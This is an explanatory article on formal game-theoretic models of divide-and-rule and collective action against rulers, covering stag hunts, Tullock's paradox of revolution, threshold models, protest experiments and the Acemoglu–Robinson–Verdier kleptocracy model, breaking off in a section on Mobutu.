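# Formal models of how rulers break opposing coalitions

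## What divide-and-rule means in game theory

Divide-and-rule, in Latin *divide et impera*, is the practice of holding power by keeping opponents from joining forces. Julius Caesar relied partly on it in his wars in Gaul, rewarding some tribes and threatening others so that he could face them one at a time. The practice also bears on the question of why some rulers last for decades even though they make nearly all of their subjects poorer and a united population could overwhelm their forces. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the Congo from 1965 to 1997, was one such ruler.

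Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can explain such cases without old hatreds or ignorance, though these may account for some of them. Subjects may know exactly how much the ruler harms them and bear each other no ill will, and each may still do best by not resisting, given what the others are going to do. In the models, the *ruler* is a single actor who gains if the others fail to act together, whether a dictator, an outside briber or the leader in a laboratory experiment. A *group* is a set of people, such as a region or a trade union, that the model treats as one player.

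### Basic notions

A *payoff* is a number that measures an outcome's net value to a player. A strike that wins a worker 100 in extra pay and costs 30 in lost wages has a payoff of 70. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A game can have several equilibria. For example, everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left. The players won't necessarily reach the best one.

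A strategy is *dominant* if it is a player's best choice whatever the others do. The usual example is the prisoners' dilemma, in which the police question two suspects in separate rooms. Dixit and Nalebuff explain in *Prisoners' Dilemma* that a suspect whose partner confesses does better to confess too, because a lone holdout gets an especially harsh sentence. A suspect whose partner keeps silent also does better by confessing, because a witness for the state gets favourable treatment. So both confess, although both would be better off if both kept silent.

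An *externality* is the effect of one player's choice on the payoffs of others who had no say in it. *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement* (Che and Spier, 2008) studies lawsuits in which several plaintiffs sue one defendant. The plaintiffs share the fixed costs of litigation, so each one who settles leaves the others with a larger share. The defendant can exploit this to settle with the plaintiffs for less than their claims are jointly worth.

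A player is *pivotal* if that player's choice decides the collective outcome, given what the others do. When a committee of five votes three to two, each member of the majority is pivotal, but when it votes four to one, nobody is. The *discount factor*, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next period's payoff relative to this period's, so a higher δ means more patience. For a person with a δ of 0.9, a payment of 100 next year is worth 90 now, and an income of 1 in every period from today onwards is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10. *Commitment* is the ability to make a promise or threat that one will still carry out when doing so is no longer in one's interest. A house buyer who has lodged the price with a notary has this ability, but one who offers to pay some time after moving in may not.

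### A stag hunt between two groups

The stag hunt is the simplest game in which a ruler has a coalition to break. It is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. In the political version, two groups, A and B, live under a ruler whom they can remove only if both resist. A group that resists loses 2, whether or not the resistance succeeds. If both resist, each gains 6. The table gives A's payoff first.

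| | B resists | B stays passive |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | 4, 4 | −2, 0 |
| **A stays passive** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria in which the groups do not randomise: both resist, or both stay passive. Which one occurs depends on what each group expects the other to do. Suppose A thinks that B will resist with probability *p*. Resisting then gives A an expected payoff of 6*p* − 2, and staying passive gives 0, so A resists if *p* is at least 1/3. A should therefore resist even if it thinks B is only 50% likely to do so.

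Now the ruler offers B a little more than 4, say 4.1, on the sole condition that B stays passive. B can get at most 4 by resisting, so passivity is now its dominant strategy. A can foresee this and knows that it would lose 2 by resisting alone and achieve nothing, so it also gives up, without being paid. If the 6 that each group stood to gain is money that the ruler would otherwise take, the ruler pays 4.1 to keep 12. B loses nothing by the deal, while A, which had no say in it, is worse off by 4 than under joint resistance.

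A smaller bribe makes joint resistance more fragile but doesn't rule it out. If the ruler offers B an amount *b*, B resists only if it thinks A will resist with probability at least (2 + *b*)/6. A bribe of 1 raises the required probability from 1/3 to 1/2, and a bribe of 2.5 raises it to 3/4. Joint resistance remains an equilibrium until *b* passes 4, when the required probability exceeds 1.

The result depends on B believing that the ruler will pay and, most importantly, on A being unable to make B a counter-offer. A need not know of the bribe. If the ruler keeps it secret, A may resist alone and lose 2, but the ruler still survives. If A could bind itself to hand over its whole gain from joint resistance, B would have up to 8 to gain by resisting, and the ruler would have to pay more than 8. With 12 at stake, the ruler would still gain from paying the bribe, but much less. Che and Spier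 likewise find that plaintiffs can raise their joint payoff through payments among themselves.

### What an outsider can do to two games

Bribery is not the only way to divide opponents, and they may be cooperating in games other than a stag hunt. In *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010) observe that lawyers, historians and political writers use the maxim loosely for related ideas that work in different ways. They sort these ideas by the game the players would otherwise be playing, either a stag hunt or an indefinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma. In both games, the players would do better as a group if they cooperated. The wish for safety draws them away from cooperation in the stag hunt, and the prospect of a short-run gain does so in the prisoners' dilemma. Posner and colleagues add to each game an outside party who would be harmed by cooperation and may sabotage communication,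 pay bribes or impose penalties. They use small numerical examples to show how differently these tools work in the two games.

In the stag hunt, cutting communication may be enough. The two groups want the same thing and lack only confidence in each other, so one honest conversation could lead both to resist. A ruler who prevents it can keep each group's estimate of the other's probability of resisting below the threshold of 1/3. Penalties are less reliable than they look because a fallen ruler cannot punish anyone, so in many cases a threatened penalty falls only on a group that resists alone and fails. If that penalty is *f*, a group resists when it thinks the probability that the other will resist is at least (2 + *f*)/(6 + *f*). A penalty of 6 raises the threshold to 2/3, but no penalty can raise it to 1. The bribe does not have this weakness, because B's passivity keeps the ruler in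 office and able to pay. A threat has the same effect only if the ruler can punish during the uprising, before its outcome is known.

In a prisoners' dilemma between two groups, suppose each can spend 3 per period on a common defence, and each contribution is worth 2 to each group. If both contribute, each ends up with 1. If only one contributes, it gets −1 and the other gets 2. In a single round, withholding is dominant, so a ruler doesn't need to do anything to keep the groups divided. Cooperation becomes possible when the game continues with no known end, because each group can threaten to stop contributing for good once the other stops. Continued cooperation is then worth 1/(1 − δ) to each group, where δ is the discount factor, while withholding brings 2 now and nothing afterwards. The groups can therefore cooperate if δ is at least 1/2.

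Here the price of a defector depends on patience. With a δ of 0.6, continued cooperation is worth 2.5, and a one-off bribe of just over 0.5 breaks it. With a δ of 0.9, it is worth 10, and the bribe has to exceed 8. A penalty reduces the value of cooperating. If the ruler makes every contributor lose a further 0.5 per period, cooperation needs a δ of at least 0.75. Sabotaging communication also works differently than in the stag hunt. A promise made before play is worth little when both sides are tempted to break it, but each group needs to know what the other has done in order to retaliate. The ruler therefore benefits from hiding a real defection, so that defectors escape punishment, or from faking one, so that loyal partners stop cooperating.

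Dividing people is not wrong in itself. Posner and colleagues discuss when it raises social welfare and when it lowers it, and antitrust law is among their applications. An authority that promises leniency to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess is dividing a coalition, which benefits everyone who buys the product. In a 1787 letter to Thomas Jefferson, James Madison called divide and rule a reprobated axiom of tyranny and in the same sentence recommended it, with qualifications, for governing a republic.

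### Where the definition stops

Divide-and-rule can be defined as changing the payoffs or beliefs of some opponents so that a coalition able to defeat the ruler does not form or hold. This definition covers these cases but not everything a ruler does to stay in power.

Plain repression is not divide-and-rule. If the ruler disarms both groups, they can no longer win together. If the ruler raises the cost of resistance from 2 to 7 for everybody, winning is no longer worthwhile, since it brings each group only 6. After the bribe to B, by contrast, the two groups could still win, and resisting would give them a combined 8 instead of the 4.1 they get by staying passive, but they fail to collect that gain. The distinction is less clear when the ruler represses selectively. A threat against B alone, if strong enough to keep B from resisting, defeats A without touching it, so the ruler divides the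 groups by force instead of money.

Buying everyone's loyalty differs from divide-and-rule because it leaves no victim. Paying both groups 4.1 would cost the ruler 8.2 and leave each better off than after a successful revolt, so neither would gain by joining a coalition. Divide-and-rule is cheaper because the ruler pays only one pivotal group and relies on the externality to keep the other from revolting.

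In practice, divide-and-rule is hardest to distinguish from an opposition that fails without interference. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, use a game that contains both kinds of failure. A leader can take 6 units from one or both of two responders, and half of what the leader takes is wasted. The attempt fails only if both responders pay the cost of a challenge. If the leader robs both, they face a stag hunt, and the leader may get away with it merely because neither expects the other to act. If the leader robs one and passes 1 of the 3 units of loot to the other, a beneficiary who cares only about material payoffs will never challenge, so the victim does not either. In both cases, an observer sees people suffer an injustice and do nothing. But if each responder were sure the other was ready to challenge, both would challenge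 after the double robbery, while the beneficiary of the bribe still would not.

An opposition can also be divided without anyone having divided it. Cunningham (2011), in *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede*, compared movements for self-determination and found that states made concessions to internally divided movements at a much higher rate than to unitary ones, although concessions to unitary movements seemed to settle disputes better. A government that makes an offer to a divided movement may be exploiting its splits, or it may be conceding to people who had split long before. A payment to some opponents is therefore weak evidence of divide-and-rule unless there is reason to think that the opponents would otherwise have held together.

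In the remaining case, the ruler pays nobody and punishes nobody, and only spreads doubt about whether the others will turn up. If A and B each thought the other had a 1/2 chance of turning up, and a rumour lowers both estimates below 1/3, the ruler has defeated a coalition that would have formed. This counts as divide-and-rule because the definition includes beliefs. If both estimates were 1/4 to begin with, the opposition would have failed without the rumour. A rumour is also weaker than a bribe. Listeners have reason to discount a message that the ruler would send whether or not it was true, and one well-attended public meeting can undo its effect, but the meeting would not change B's reason for staying at home if B had been bribed.

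Doubt about the ruler's aims can do more harm. In *First They Came for the Others*, Che, Huang and Lim (2026) model an attacker who moves against one victim while a second looks on. The second sees whether the first fights back before deciding whether to join, so she need not fear fighting alone. She would always join if she knew she was next, and stays out only if she thinks it likely enough that the attacker wants nothing from her. In their numerical example, fighting jointly leaves a 20 per cent chance of conquest and does her 40 per cent as much harm as conquest would, so she joins only if she puts the chance of being next above 60 per cent.

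A higher cost of attack can therefore help the attacker. A costly or shocking attack suggests a special grievance against that victim, which reassures the bystander. In the same example, where the attacker's gain from a conquest lies between 0 and 1, united resistance deters every attack at costs between 0.2 and 0.25. At 0.25 the reassuring interpretation becomes tenable, and if the victims settle on it, the probability of an attack jumps from zero to about 94 per cent. United resistance also remains a possible equilibrium above that cost.

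Attacking the victims one at a time is also divide-and-rule by the definition above, even if the attacker uses no propaganda. If the attacker struck both at once, each would know she was a target, and they would fight together. When the attacker starts with one, the other can't be sure she is a target too. Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian communist leader, described removing his opponents slice by slice as "salami tactics". In Che and colleagues' interpretation, each faction could believe that the attack on its neighbour was part of a quarrel that didn't involve it.

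## Free riding and the paradox of revolution

The stag hunt treats groups A and B as single players, but in reality each member of a group decides separately, which can make an opposition fail even if the ruler does nothing.

### Why large groups fail to act

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) explained why people with a common interest often do nothing to further it. A lower tax or a better government also benefits those who did not fight for it, so each person has a reason to leave the fight to others. Economists call this *free riding*.

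Free riding gets worse as the group grows. Suppose a campaign costs the person who runs it 10 and brings the group a total of 100, which the members share equally. In a group of 5, each member gets 20, so someone who runs the campaign alone still gains 10. In a group of 50, each member gets 2, so a lone campaigner loses 8, even though the campaign brings the group ten times what it costs. Political freedom, unlike money, does not shrink when more people share it. But in a large group one person's effort hardly changes the chance of winning it, so the temptation to free-ride remains.

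Olson concluded that large groups act only if their members have a *selective incentive*, a reward or punishment that depends on what the individual does and not on the collective outcome. As Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït explain in the review *Revolutions and rational choice* (2024), Olson thought social pressure works only where members meet face to face, and that large groups depend mainly on economic rewards. Rulers can also use selective incentives, such as jobs and prison sentences, and usually have more of them available than their opponents do.

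### Joining compared with staying at home

Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, applied this reasoning to a citizen who would benefit from the ruler's fall. In slightly simplified notation, *V* is the value of a better government to the citizen, *p* is the probability that the revolution succeeds without them, and *d* is the amount by which their joining raises that probability. Participants receive a private reward *R*, such as a post in the new government, if the revolution succeeds, and suffer a penalty *P* if it fails. They also face an expected loss *J* from injury in the fighting, and may get some entertainment *E* out of taking part. The two choices are then worth:

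- Staying at home: *pV*
- Joining: (*p* + *d*)*V* + (*p* + *d*)*R* − (1 − *p* − *d*)*P* − *J* + *E*

The term *pV* appears in both lines because the citizen enjoys the better government whether or not they join the revolt. Subtracting the first line from the second leaves only *dV* of this shared benefit, and *d* is close to zero in a large population. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on the private rewards and risks, *pR* − (1 − *p*)*P* − *J* + *E*.

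Suppose the better government is worth 1,000 to the citizen, the revolution has a 30 per cent chance of success, and one more participant raises that chance by one in 100,000. Participants receive a reward worth 50 if the revolution succeeds and a penalty of 60 if it fails. They also expect injuries equivalent to a loss of 5 and entertainment worth 2. Staying at home is then worth 300 and joining about 270. Doubling the value of the better government would shrink this gap of 30 by only 0.01, but raising the reward to about 150 would close it. With neither a reward nor a penalty, the citizen would still stay at home, because the expected injury outweighs the entertainment by 3. In a conspiracy of ten people, one more member might raise the chance of success from 30 to 40 per cent. With the original reward and penalty, joining would then be worth 81 more than staying out.

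Greater misery therefore need not make a revolution more likely, because it raises *V*, which hardly affects the choice. Apolte (2016), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Revolution and Dictatorship*, reconstructed the argument and likewise found that individual choices alone do not imply a consistent relation between a population's deprivation and the probability of a successful uprising. Cantoni, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Protests*, examined 1.2 million protest events in 218 countries between 1980 and 2020 and found that protests were only weakly related to a country's economic performance from year to year. This supports Tullock only indirectly, because joining a protest is usually much less dangerous than joining a revolution.

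### Objections and replies

Many people join revolts because they think it right or find it exhilarating. Tullock's *E* allows for some of this, though he expected people to accept only mild risks for fun. Courtois and colleagues review later work in which Silver added a sense of duty to class, country or God, and Hirschman argued that the effort itself can be one of the benefits. Wood found that some peasants who supported El Salvador's rebels acted out of moral outrage and valued defiance whether or not it helped the rebels win, so a rumour that the rebellion was failing would give them no reason to stay at home.

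Brian Barry pointed out in 1970 that if any motive can count as a selective incentive, the theory fits every revolt and so can't predict any. It is testable only if researchers measure motives separately from participation. Cantoni, Kao and colleagues report that people who are prosocial, value liberty highly or have friends who share their political views are more likely to protest. These are correlations, but they let researchers identify likely protesters by something other than the fact that they protested.

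Leaders can also organise the rewards. Popkin's 1979 study of Vietnam, discussed by Courtois and colleagues, compares two famines in the provinces of Nghệ An and Hà Tĩnh. The one at the turn of the century killed thirty thousand people without causing widespread protest, while a less severe one in 1930–1931 coincided with a revolt against the French. Popkin attributed the difference to organisation, since by 1930 there were more than three hundred communists to communicate and coordinate. Religious movements and, later, the communist-led Viet Minh also helped peasants in court and negotiated lower rents, but only for those who joined. If Popkin is right, a ruler may gain more by arresting or buying off a few hundred organisers than by relieving a famine.

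Courtois and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why anyone would take on the work of building the organisation before it had rewards to hand out. One reply is that leaders gain prestige and power, but Lenin can hardly have been counting on office, since he told young workers in Zurich in January 1917 that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles. Courtois and colleagues also point out that the Viet Minh opened schools and returned communal land to the villages. These benefits did not depend on who had joined, and may have won at least as much support as the selective ones.

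Small groups have a simpler solution, because their members can see who shirks and punish them. In the numerical example, the citizen would take part if the neighbours' contempt reduced the payoff from shirking by more than 30. Sailors planning a mutiny used another device, which Leeson described in 2010. They signed a round robin, a document with the names written in a circle so that a captain who found it could not tell who had signed first. Each sailor could see how many others had committed, and the mutiny could begin once there were enough. Leeson found such contracts for crews of about twenty but hardly any on a larger scale. A mass movement can consist of many small groups, but these then have to coordinate with one another, and the ruler can bribe one of them, as in the stag hunt.

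Critics also complain that the theory predicts too few revolts. Revolutions are in fact rare. Courtois and colleagues cite four scholars whose counts for 1900 to 1980 range from nine to seventeen. But this does not explain why vast numbers of people joined the ones that happened. Tullock's formula offers an explanation if *p* can change. In the example, the citizen stays at home when the revolution has a 30 per cent chance but joins when it has a 58 per cent chance, because the reward is then more likely and the penalty less likely. If each new participant makes others more confident of success, many people may come to want to join a revolt that nobody wanted to start.

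### Thresholds and cascades

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described such processes in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must have joined before that person does. Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first person joins a protest alone, the second joins because one person has, the third joins because two have, and so on until all ten are protesting. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first would still join, but nobody else would, because everyone else would need at least two people to have joined already. This change raises the average threshold only from 4.5 to 4.6, but it reduces the protest from ten people to one.

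A ruler can therefore prevent most of a protest by influencing one well-placed person. A bribe or threat that makes the second person wait for one more protester keeps nine people at home. The same bribe or threat to the tenth person would keep only that person at home.

The method works less well when several people share each threshold. If there are twenty people, two at each level from 0 to 9, raising one person's threshold from 1 to 2 does not change the final turnout. To stop the protest at the first two people, the ruler would have to raise the thresholds of four others to 3. In the original example, the opposition could also bring everyone out again by adding one person willing to protest alone.

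The ruler also needs to know each person's threshold. In *Sparks and Prairie Fires* (1989) and *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran argued that people under a repressive ruler hide their opposition, so neither the ruler nor the opponents know how close the country is to an uprising. He used this to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions, and those in Eastern Europe in 1989, surprised even their participants. Hidden opposition also makes it hard to find the second person in the chain. A ruler may spend heavily on well-known critics when the protest depends on somebody who has never complained in public.

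In threshold models, someone still has to go first. Kuran suggested that the first protesters overestimate their influence or feel a moral duty to act. Courtois and colleagues find both explanations inconsistent. People who don't know others' real opinions have no reason to expect a cascade, and people who are ready to sacrifice themselves should not need to wait for a triggering event. But Apolte criticises Tullock for overlooking unintended revolutions, which can grow out of situations where taking part requires little sacrifice. People at a funeral or in a bread queue, for example, may start one without meaning to.

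### Attacking a regime of uncertain strength

Economists have developed a related model, called a *global game*, in which people's willingness to join depends on what they know about the ruler's strength. In a simple version, a regime of strength θ falls if the share of citizens who attack it exceeds θ. A citizen who attacks gets 1 − *c* if the regime falls and −*c* if it survives, where *c* is between 0 and 1. A citizen who stays home gets 0. If everybody knew θ exactly and it lay between 0 and 1, there would be two equilibria, as in the stag hunt, one in which all citizens attack and one in which none do.

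Now suppose that each citizen knows θ only through a private estimate with a small random error. Citizens attack if their estimate is low enough, so at one estimate a citizen is indifferent between attacking and staying at home. That citizen does not know whether their error is high or low compared with other people's, so they think the share of citizens with lower estimates, who will attack, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

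Let θ\* be the strength below which the regime falls. The indifferent citizen thinks the attack will succeed with probability 1 − θ\*. Attacking is then worth 1 − θ\* − *c* on average, which must equal 0 because this citizen is indifferent, so θ\* = 1 − *c*. The small errors leave only one equilibrium, in which the regime falls whenever θ is below 1 − *c*.

If attacking costs 0.3, every regime weaker than 0.7 falls. A ruler who imposes a further penalty of 0.2 on each attacker, whatever the outcome, lowers the cutoff one for one, to 0.5. The penalty therefore saves a regime of strength 0.6. If the errors are small enough, hardly anyone attacks this regime, so the ruler rarely has to punish anyone. Such a penalty is an *off-path threat*, a response the ruler never has to carry out because expecting it deters the challenge. If the ruler can punish attackers only when the regime survives, the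 same penalty lowers the cutoff only to about 0.58.

In this game, concentrating the penalty on fewer citizens does not reduce the total penalty needed. A penalty of 0.4 on half the citizens lowers the cutoff by 0.2, just as a penalty of 0.2 on everyone does, because only the average penalty matters. The result differs in the ten-person example because a single person can break the chain there.

The game also removes free riding by assumption. The gain of 1 goes only to those who attacked, so it corresponds to Tullock's *R*, not his *V*. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who used such a model in 2010, justified this restriction by supposing that participants win privileged status after the revolution or take satisfaction in having taken part. If everybody received the gain, nobody in this large population would accept even a small loss to attack.

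### Does turnout encourage or replace one's own?

In the threshold and regime-change models, people are more willing to protest when they expect others to. Free riding could make them less willing, because they can leave the protesting to others. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested this with students in Hong Kong around the annual pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. A week before the march, they asked the students whether they planned to go and what share of the other participants in the study they thought planned to. The true share was 17 per cent. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students this figure, and two weeks after the march they asked everyone whether they had gone.

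The information raised the expectations of students who had guessed too low and lowered those of students who had guessed too high. The table gives the results for the 1,234 students who completed all three surveys.

| First guess | Effect on expected turnout of other students | Marched without the information | Marched with the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | +4.5 points | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
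| Above 17% | −9.5 points | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students were less likely to march if they learned that more of the others planned to go than they had thought, and more likely if they learned that fewer did. Each additional percentage point of expected turnout lowered a student's own probability of marching by about 0.55 percentage points. Only 37 students marched, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and the difference in the first row is only marginally significant. But the effect has the same direction in both rows. A common worry about experiments is that participants do what the researchers seem to recommend, but that would be expected to produce the opposite result.

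Cantoni and colleagues suggest several reasons. Students may have thought that a large march did not need them, or that it was more likely to provoke a crackdown. Marching in a small crowd may also have been a better way to show friends their convictions. The researchers do not expect the result to hold everywhere. Hong Kong's government tolerated the march at the time, and the march was part of a long-running movement. They think turnout is more likely to encourage further turnout in an uprising that will either topple a dictator or end in defeat, and where even a small protest is illegal.

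If a ruler spreads rumours that make people doubt whether others will resist, those doubts keep people at home in the stag hunt, but may lead them to protest in a case like Hong Kong.

Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, found a similar reaction among 1,510 potential climate protesters in Germany's four largest cities. They too changed beliefs by giving information to a random part of the sample, and each additional percentage point of expected participation lowered the average probability of joining by 0.67 points. In a University of Hamburg statement (2023), Perino advised organisers not to exaggerate how many people they expect. Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022), in *Political Activists as Free-Riders*, found that a European party's canvassers also did less when they learned that more colleagues would canvass than they had believed.

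Friends seem to have the opposite effect. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) gave Hong Kong students an indirect incentive to attend one protest. The incentive made them more likely to attend later protests, but only if enough people in their social network had also received it. The 2016 experiment probably did not capture this effect, since most students would already have known whether their close friends were going.

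Hager and colleagues (2025) concluded from two field experiments that political activists are not driven by what they expect their work to achieve. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier finding, because people who do not care about results have little reason to free-ride. In *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders*, Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) found in an experiment that learning about the turnout at large climate demonstrations during a German national election made people think the movement was more effective, but did not change their environmental attitudes or voting intentions. People who think a movement is effective may want to join it, or may decide that it does not need their help.

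## A kleptocrat who bribes one group against another

Two groups that have overcome free riding among their own members may still fail to remove a ruler who takes much of what they produce. In the stag hunt, the ruler broke their coalition by paying group B. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) shows that a ruler may not have to pay anybody. It models *kleptocrats*, rulers who run the state to enrich themselves, in countries where constitutions and courts barely restrain them. Hardly anyone outside a small clique seems to benefit from their rule.

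### The order of moves

Groups A and B produce different goods. The ruler can set a separate tax rate for each group and pay each a separate transfer. The money comes from taxes, from minerals that the state owns and from foreign aid. In each period, the players move in this order:

1. The ruler announces the taxes and transfers for both groups.
2. Either group may propose to remove the ruler. If neither does, the announced policy takes effect.
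3. If one group makes the proposal, the ruler replaces the announced policy with a new offer, which this period's income must cover.
4. The other group answers. If it agrees to the proposal, the ruler falls and democracy follows for good. If it refuses, the ruler stays and the new offer takes effect for this period.

Under democracy, the groups abolish taxes and share the mineral income equally, but the aid stops. After a failed challenge, everyone expects the ruler to return to the usual policy in the next period.

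### The best counteroffer

People work less when the ruler taxes them more. Suppose that a 1 per cent cut in take-home pay reduces work by 1 per cent, and each group would produce 1 if untaxed. At a tax rate τ, a group then produces 1 − τ and pays τ(1 − τ) in tax. This revenue peaks at 0.25, when the tax is 50 per cent. The group's own payoff, after subtracting the effort of working, is (1 − τ)²/2, which falls from 0.5 without a tax to 0.125 with a tax of 50 per cent.

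Now suppose that A proposes to remove a ruler who has no minerals or aid. The ruler's best reply is to exempt B from tax, tax A at 50 per cent and hand B the proceeds. B then gets 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in this period, and (1 − τ)²/2 in every later period, where τ is the usual tax. If B sides with A instead, it gets 0.5 in every period from now on. With a discount factor of δ, B therefore keeps the ruler in power if

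0.75 + δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − τ)²/2 ≥ 0.5/(1 − δ)

With a δ of 0.3 and a usual tax of 50 per cent, the left side is 0.80 and the right side 0.71, so B refuses A's proposal. A can foresee this, so it gains nothing by proposing. The same is true for B, because the ruler would bribe A if B moved first. Neither group challenges the ruler, who collects 0.25 from each in every period and never has to pay the bribe. The bribe is an off-path threat, like the penalty in the regime-change game. Here it hurts both groups, as each gets 0.125 per period instead of the 0.5 it would get under democracy.

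A failed proposal costs A nothing here, since A pays 50 per cent in any case. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the ruler could give A a reason not to propose by offering a tiny payment to groups that keep quiet. If the usual tax is lower than 50 per cent, the ruler also punishes the proposing group by raising its tax to 50 per cent.

### How patience limits the ruler

Patient groups are harder to bribe because the bribe lasts only one period, while democracy is permanent. The table gives the highest tax that the ruler can levy on both groups without outside resources. Its last column gives the aid per period that would let the ruler levy the full 50 per cent.

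| Discount factor | Highest tax on both groups | Tax revenue per period | Aid needed for the 50% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 0.41 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 18% | 0.30 | 0.3125 |
| 0.9 | 3% | 0.05 | 3.125 |

The ruler can impose the full tax without aid only if the discount factor is at most 0.4. (Equation 25 of the paper, a simplified form of the condition, omits a term and gives a limit of 0.5.) At a discount factor of 0.9, the ruler would need aid worth more than three times the two groups' total output under the full tax.

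A discount factor of 0.4 would be very low for a single year, but a period in the model lasts as long as the ruler keeps up the special offer. If people value next year's income 5 per cent less than this year's, the discount factor falls to 0.4 over about 18 years. If they value it 20 per cent less, that takes about four years. So the ruler needs either impatient subjects or a bribe that lasts for years, and in the second case B also has to trust the ruler to keep paying.

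Patience reduces how much the ruler can take but never causes the ruler to fall, because a low enough tax always makes one group willing to refuse the other's proposal. The model therefore explains how much a kleptocrat can steal but explains little about which kleptocrats fall. Acemoglu and colleagues note that some would fall if productivity or the cost of removing the ruler varied unpredictably.

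### Aid, minerals, productivity and inequality

*Aid* always helps the ruler in this model because it increases the bribe without making democracy more valuable. This holds only for aid that would stop if the ruler fell, such as payments for supporting the donor's foreign policy. Aid that would continue under democracy works like mineral income. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that Western and United Nations aid to African governments during the Cold War may have unintentionally strengthened kleptocrats. They cite studies in which aid did little for growth and some tentative evidence that it worsened governance. Both findings fit the model, but they could have many other explanations.

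*Mineral income* increases both the bribe the ruler can offer and the value of democracy to B. After a challenge, the ruler can offer B the whole of one period's mineral income. Under democracy, B would get half of it in every period, starting at once. The single payment is worth more than the permanent half-share if the discount factor is below 1/2, and less if it is above 1/2. Minerals therefore make it easier to tax impatient groups and harder to tax patient ones. With a discount factor of 0.6, aid of 0.5 per period would let the ruler raise the tax from 18 to 50 per cent. With mineral income of the same size, the ruler would have to cut it to about 9 per cent, but would still be richer than without the minerals, with a total income of 0.66 instead of 0.30.

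Kleptocracies seem to be common in resource-rich countries, such as the Congo, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Nigeria. Acemoglu and colleagues take this as a sign that the relevant discount factor is below 1/2. They may be right, but if the pattern is used to infer the discount factor, it can't also be independent evidence for the model, which would have been compatible with the opposite pattern.

Higher *productivity* makes democracy more attractive to the group the ruler has to bribe, but also raises the tax revenue available for the bribe. In the example, with a discount factor of 0.6, doubling the productivity of both groups quadruples the aid the ruler needs for the full tax, from 0.3125 to 1.25. A given amount of aid therefore helps the ruler more when the groups are poorer. Without aid or minerals, productivity does not affect the highest possible tax, because the bribe and the value of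 democracy grow in the same proportion.

Inequality between the groups restrains the ruler. According to the paper's introduction and second proposition, a more productive group is harder to buy off, though the abstract mistakenly states the opposite. The more productive group has more to gain from democracy, and the poorer group yields less revenue to bribe it with. Suppose the discount factor is 0.4, so that the ruler can only just tax two equal groups at 50 per cent. If A's productivity rises to 1.2 and B's falls to 0.8, the ruler has to cut A's tax to about 18 per cent. B still pays 50 per cent, so a powerful group limits what the ruler takes from its own members but does not necessarily protect anyone else.

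Acemoglu and colleagues use this result to explain why Botswana, with its influential cattle owners, and Mauritius, with its sugar planters, escaped the worst policies. They also acknowledge that the result depends on the order of moves. If the ruler could wait until both groups had agreed to act before choosing which one to bribe, he or she would bribe the poorer group, and inequality would help the ruler. In the example with productivities of 1.2 and 0.8, the ruler could then tax both groups at 50 per cent at any discount factor up to 0.6.

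### Testing the premises

In the model, each group acts as a single player and sacrifices nothing to mount a challenge. Both assumptions favour the opposition. If group members left one another to face the risks, or if the army shot at them, the ruler could take more. The model shows that the ruler can survive without these advantages.

The rule that both groups must agree to remove the ruler helps the ruler much more. If either group could remove the ruler alone, the ruler would have to satisfy both. Without outside resources, no policy can give both groups more than the 0.5 they would get under democracy, so the ruler could not levy any tax. The ruler also could not tax if both groups had to be offered the same terms. It is easier to offer groups different terms when they live in different regions, grow different crops or differ in ethnicity. The political scientist Robert Bates described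 how Ghana's government taxed cocoa farmers heavily while subsidising their seeds and fertiliser. It could give these subsidies to loyal farmers and withhold them from others.

The ruler also makes the last offer before B answers. In the example with a discount factor of 0.3, B prefers the ruler's offer to democracy by only 0.09, while democracy is worth an extra 0.54 to A. If A could credibly promise B a share of this gain, B would join A. Without aid or minerals, A could outbid the ruler in this way at any discount factor, because the two groups' combined payoff is always higher under democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues defend giving the ruler the last offer by arguing that politicians can use the powers of office to consolidate their rule where institutions are weak. This is plausible if the ruler controls the police and the radio, but less so if the two groups can plan in secret.

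Finally, everybody in the model knows how much the ruler can pay. If A were unsure, it might sometimes challenge a ruler who turned out to have enough money, and bribes and punishments would then occur in practice. Acemoglu and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that their results would survive such uncertainty. The attacker in the model of Che and colleagues depends on uncertainty, since potential victims who know they are both targets resist together. But this attacker cannot pay the second victim to stay out, and a ruler who can pay may be able to divide even fully informed opponents.

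### Mobutu and Trujillo

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the model with two dictators. In the 1970s, 15 to 20 per cent of the Congolese state's operating budget went directly to President Mobutu. By the early 1980s, estimates put his fortune at $5 billion. Between independence in 1960 and 1992, the country's income per head fell by more than half.

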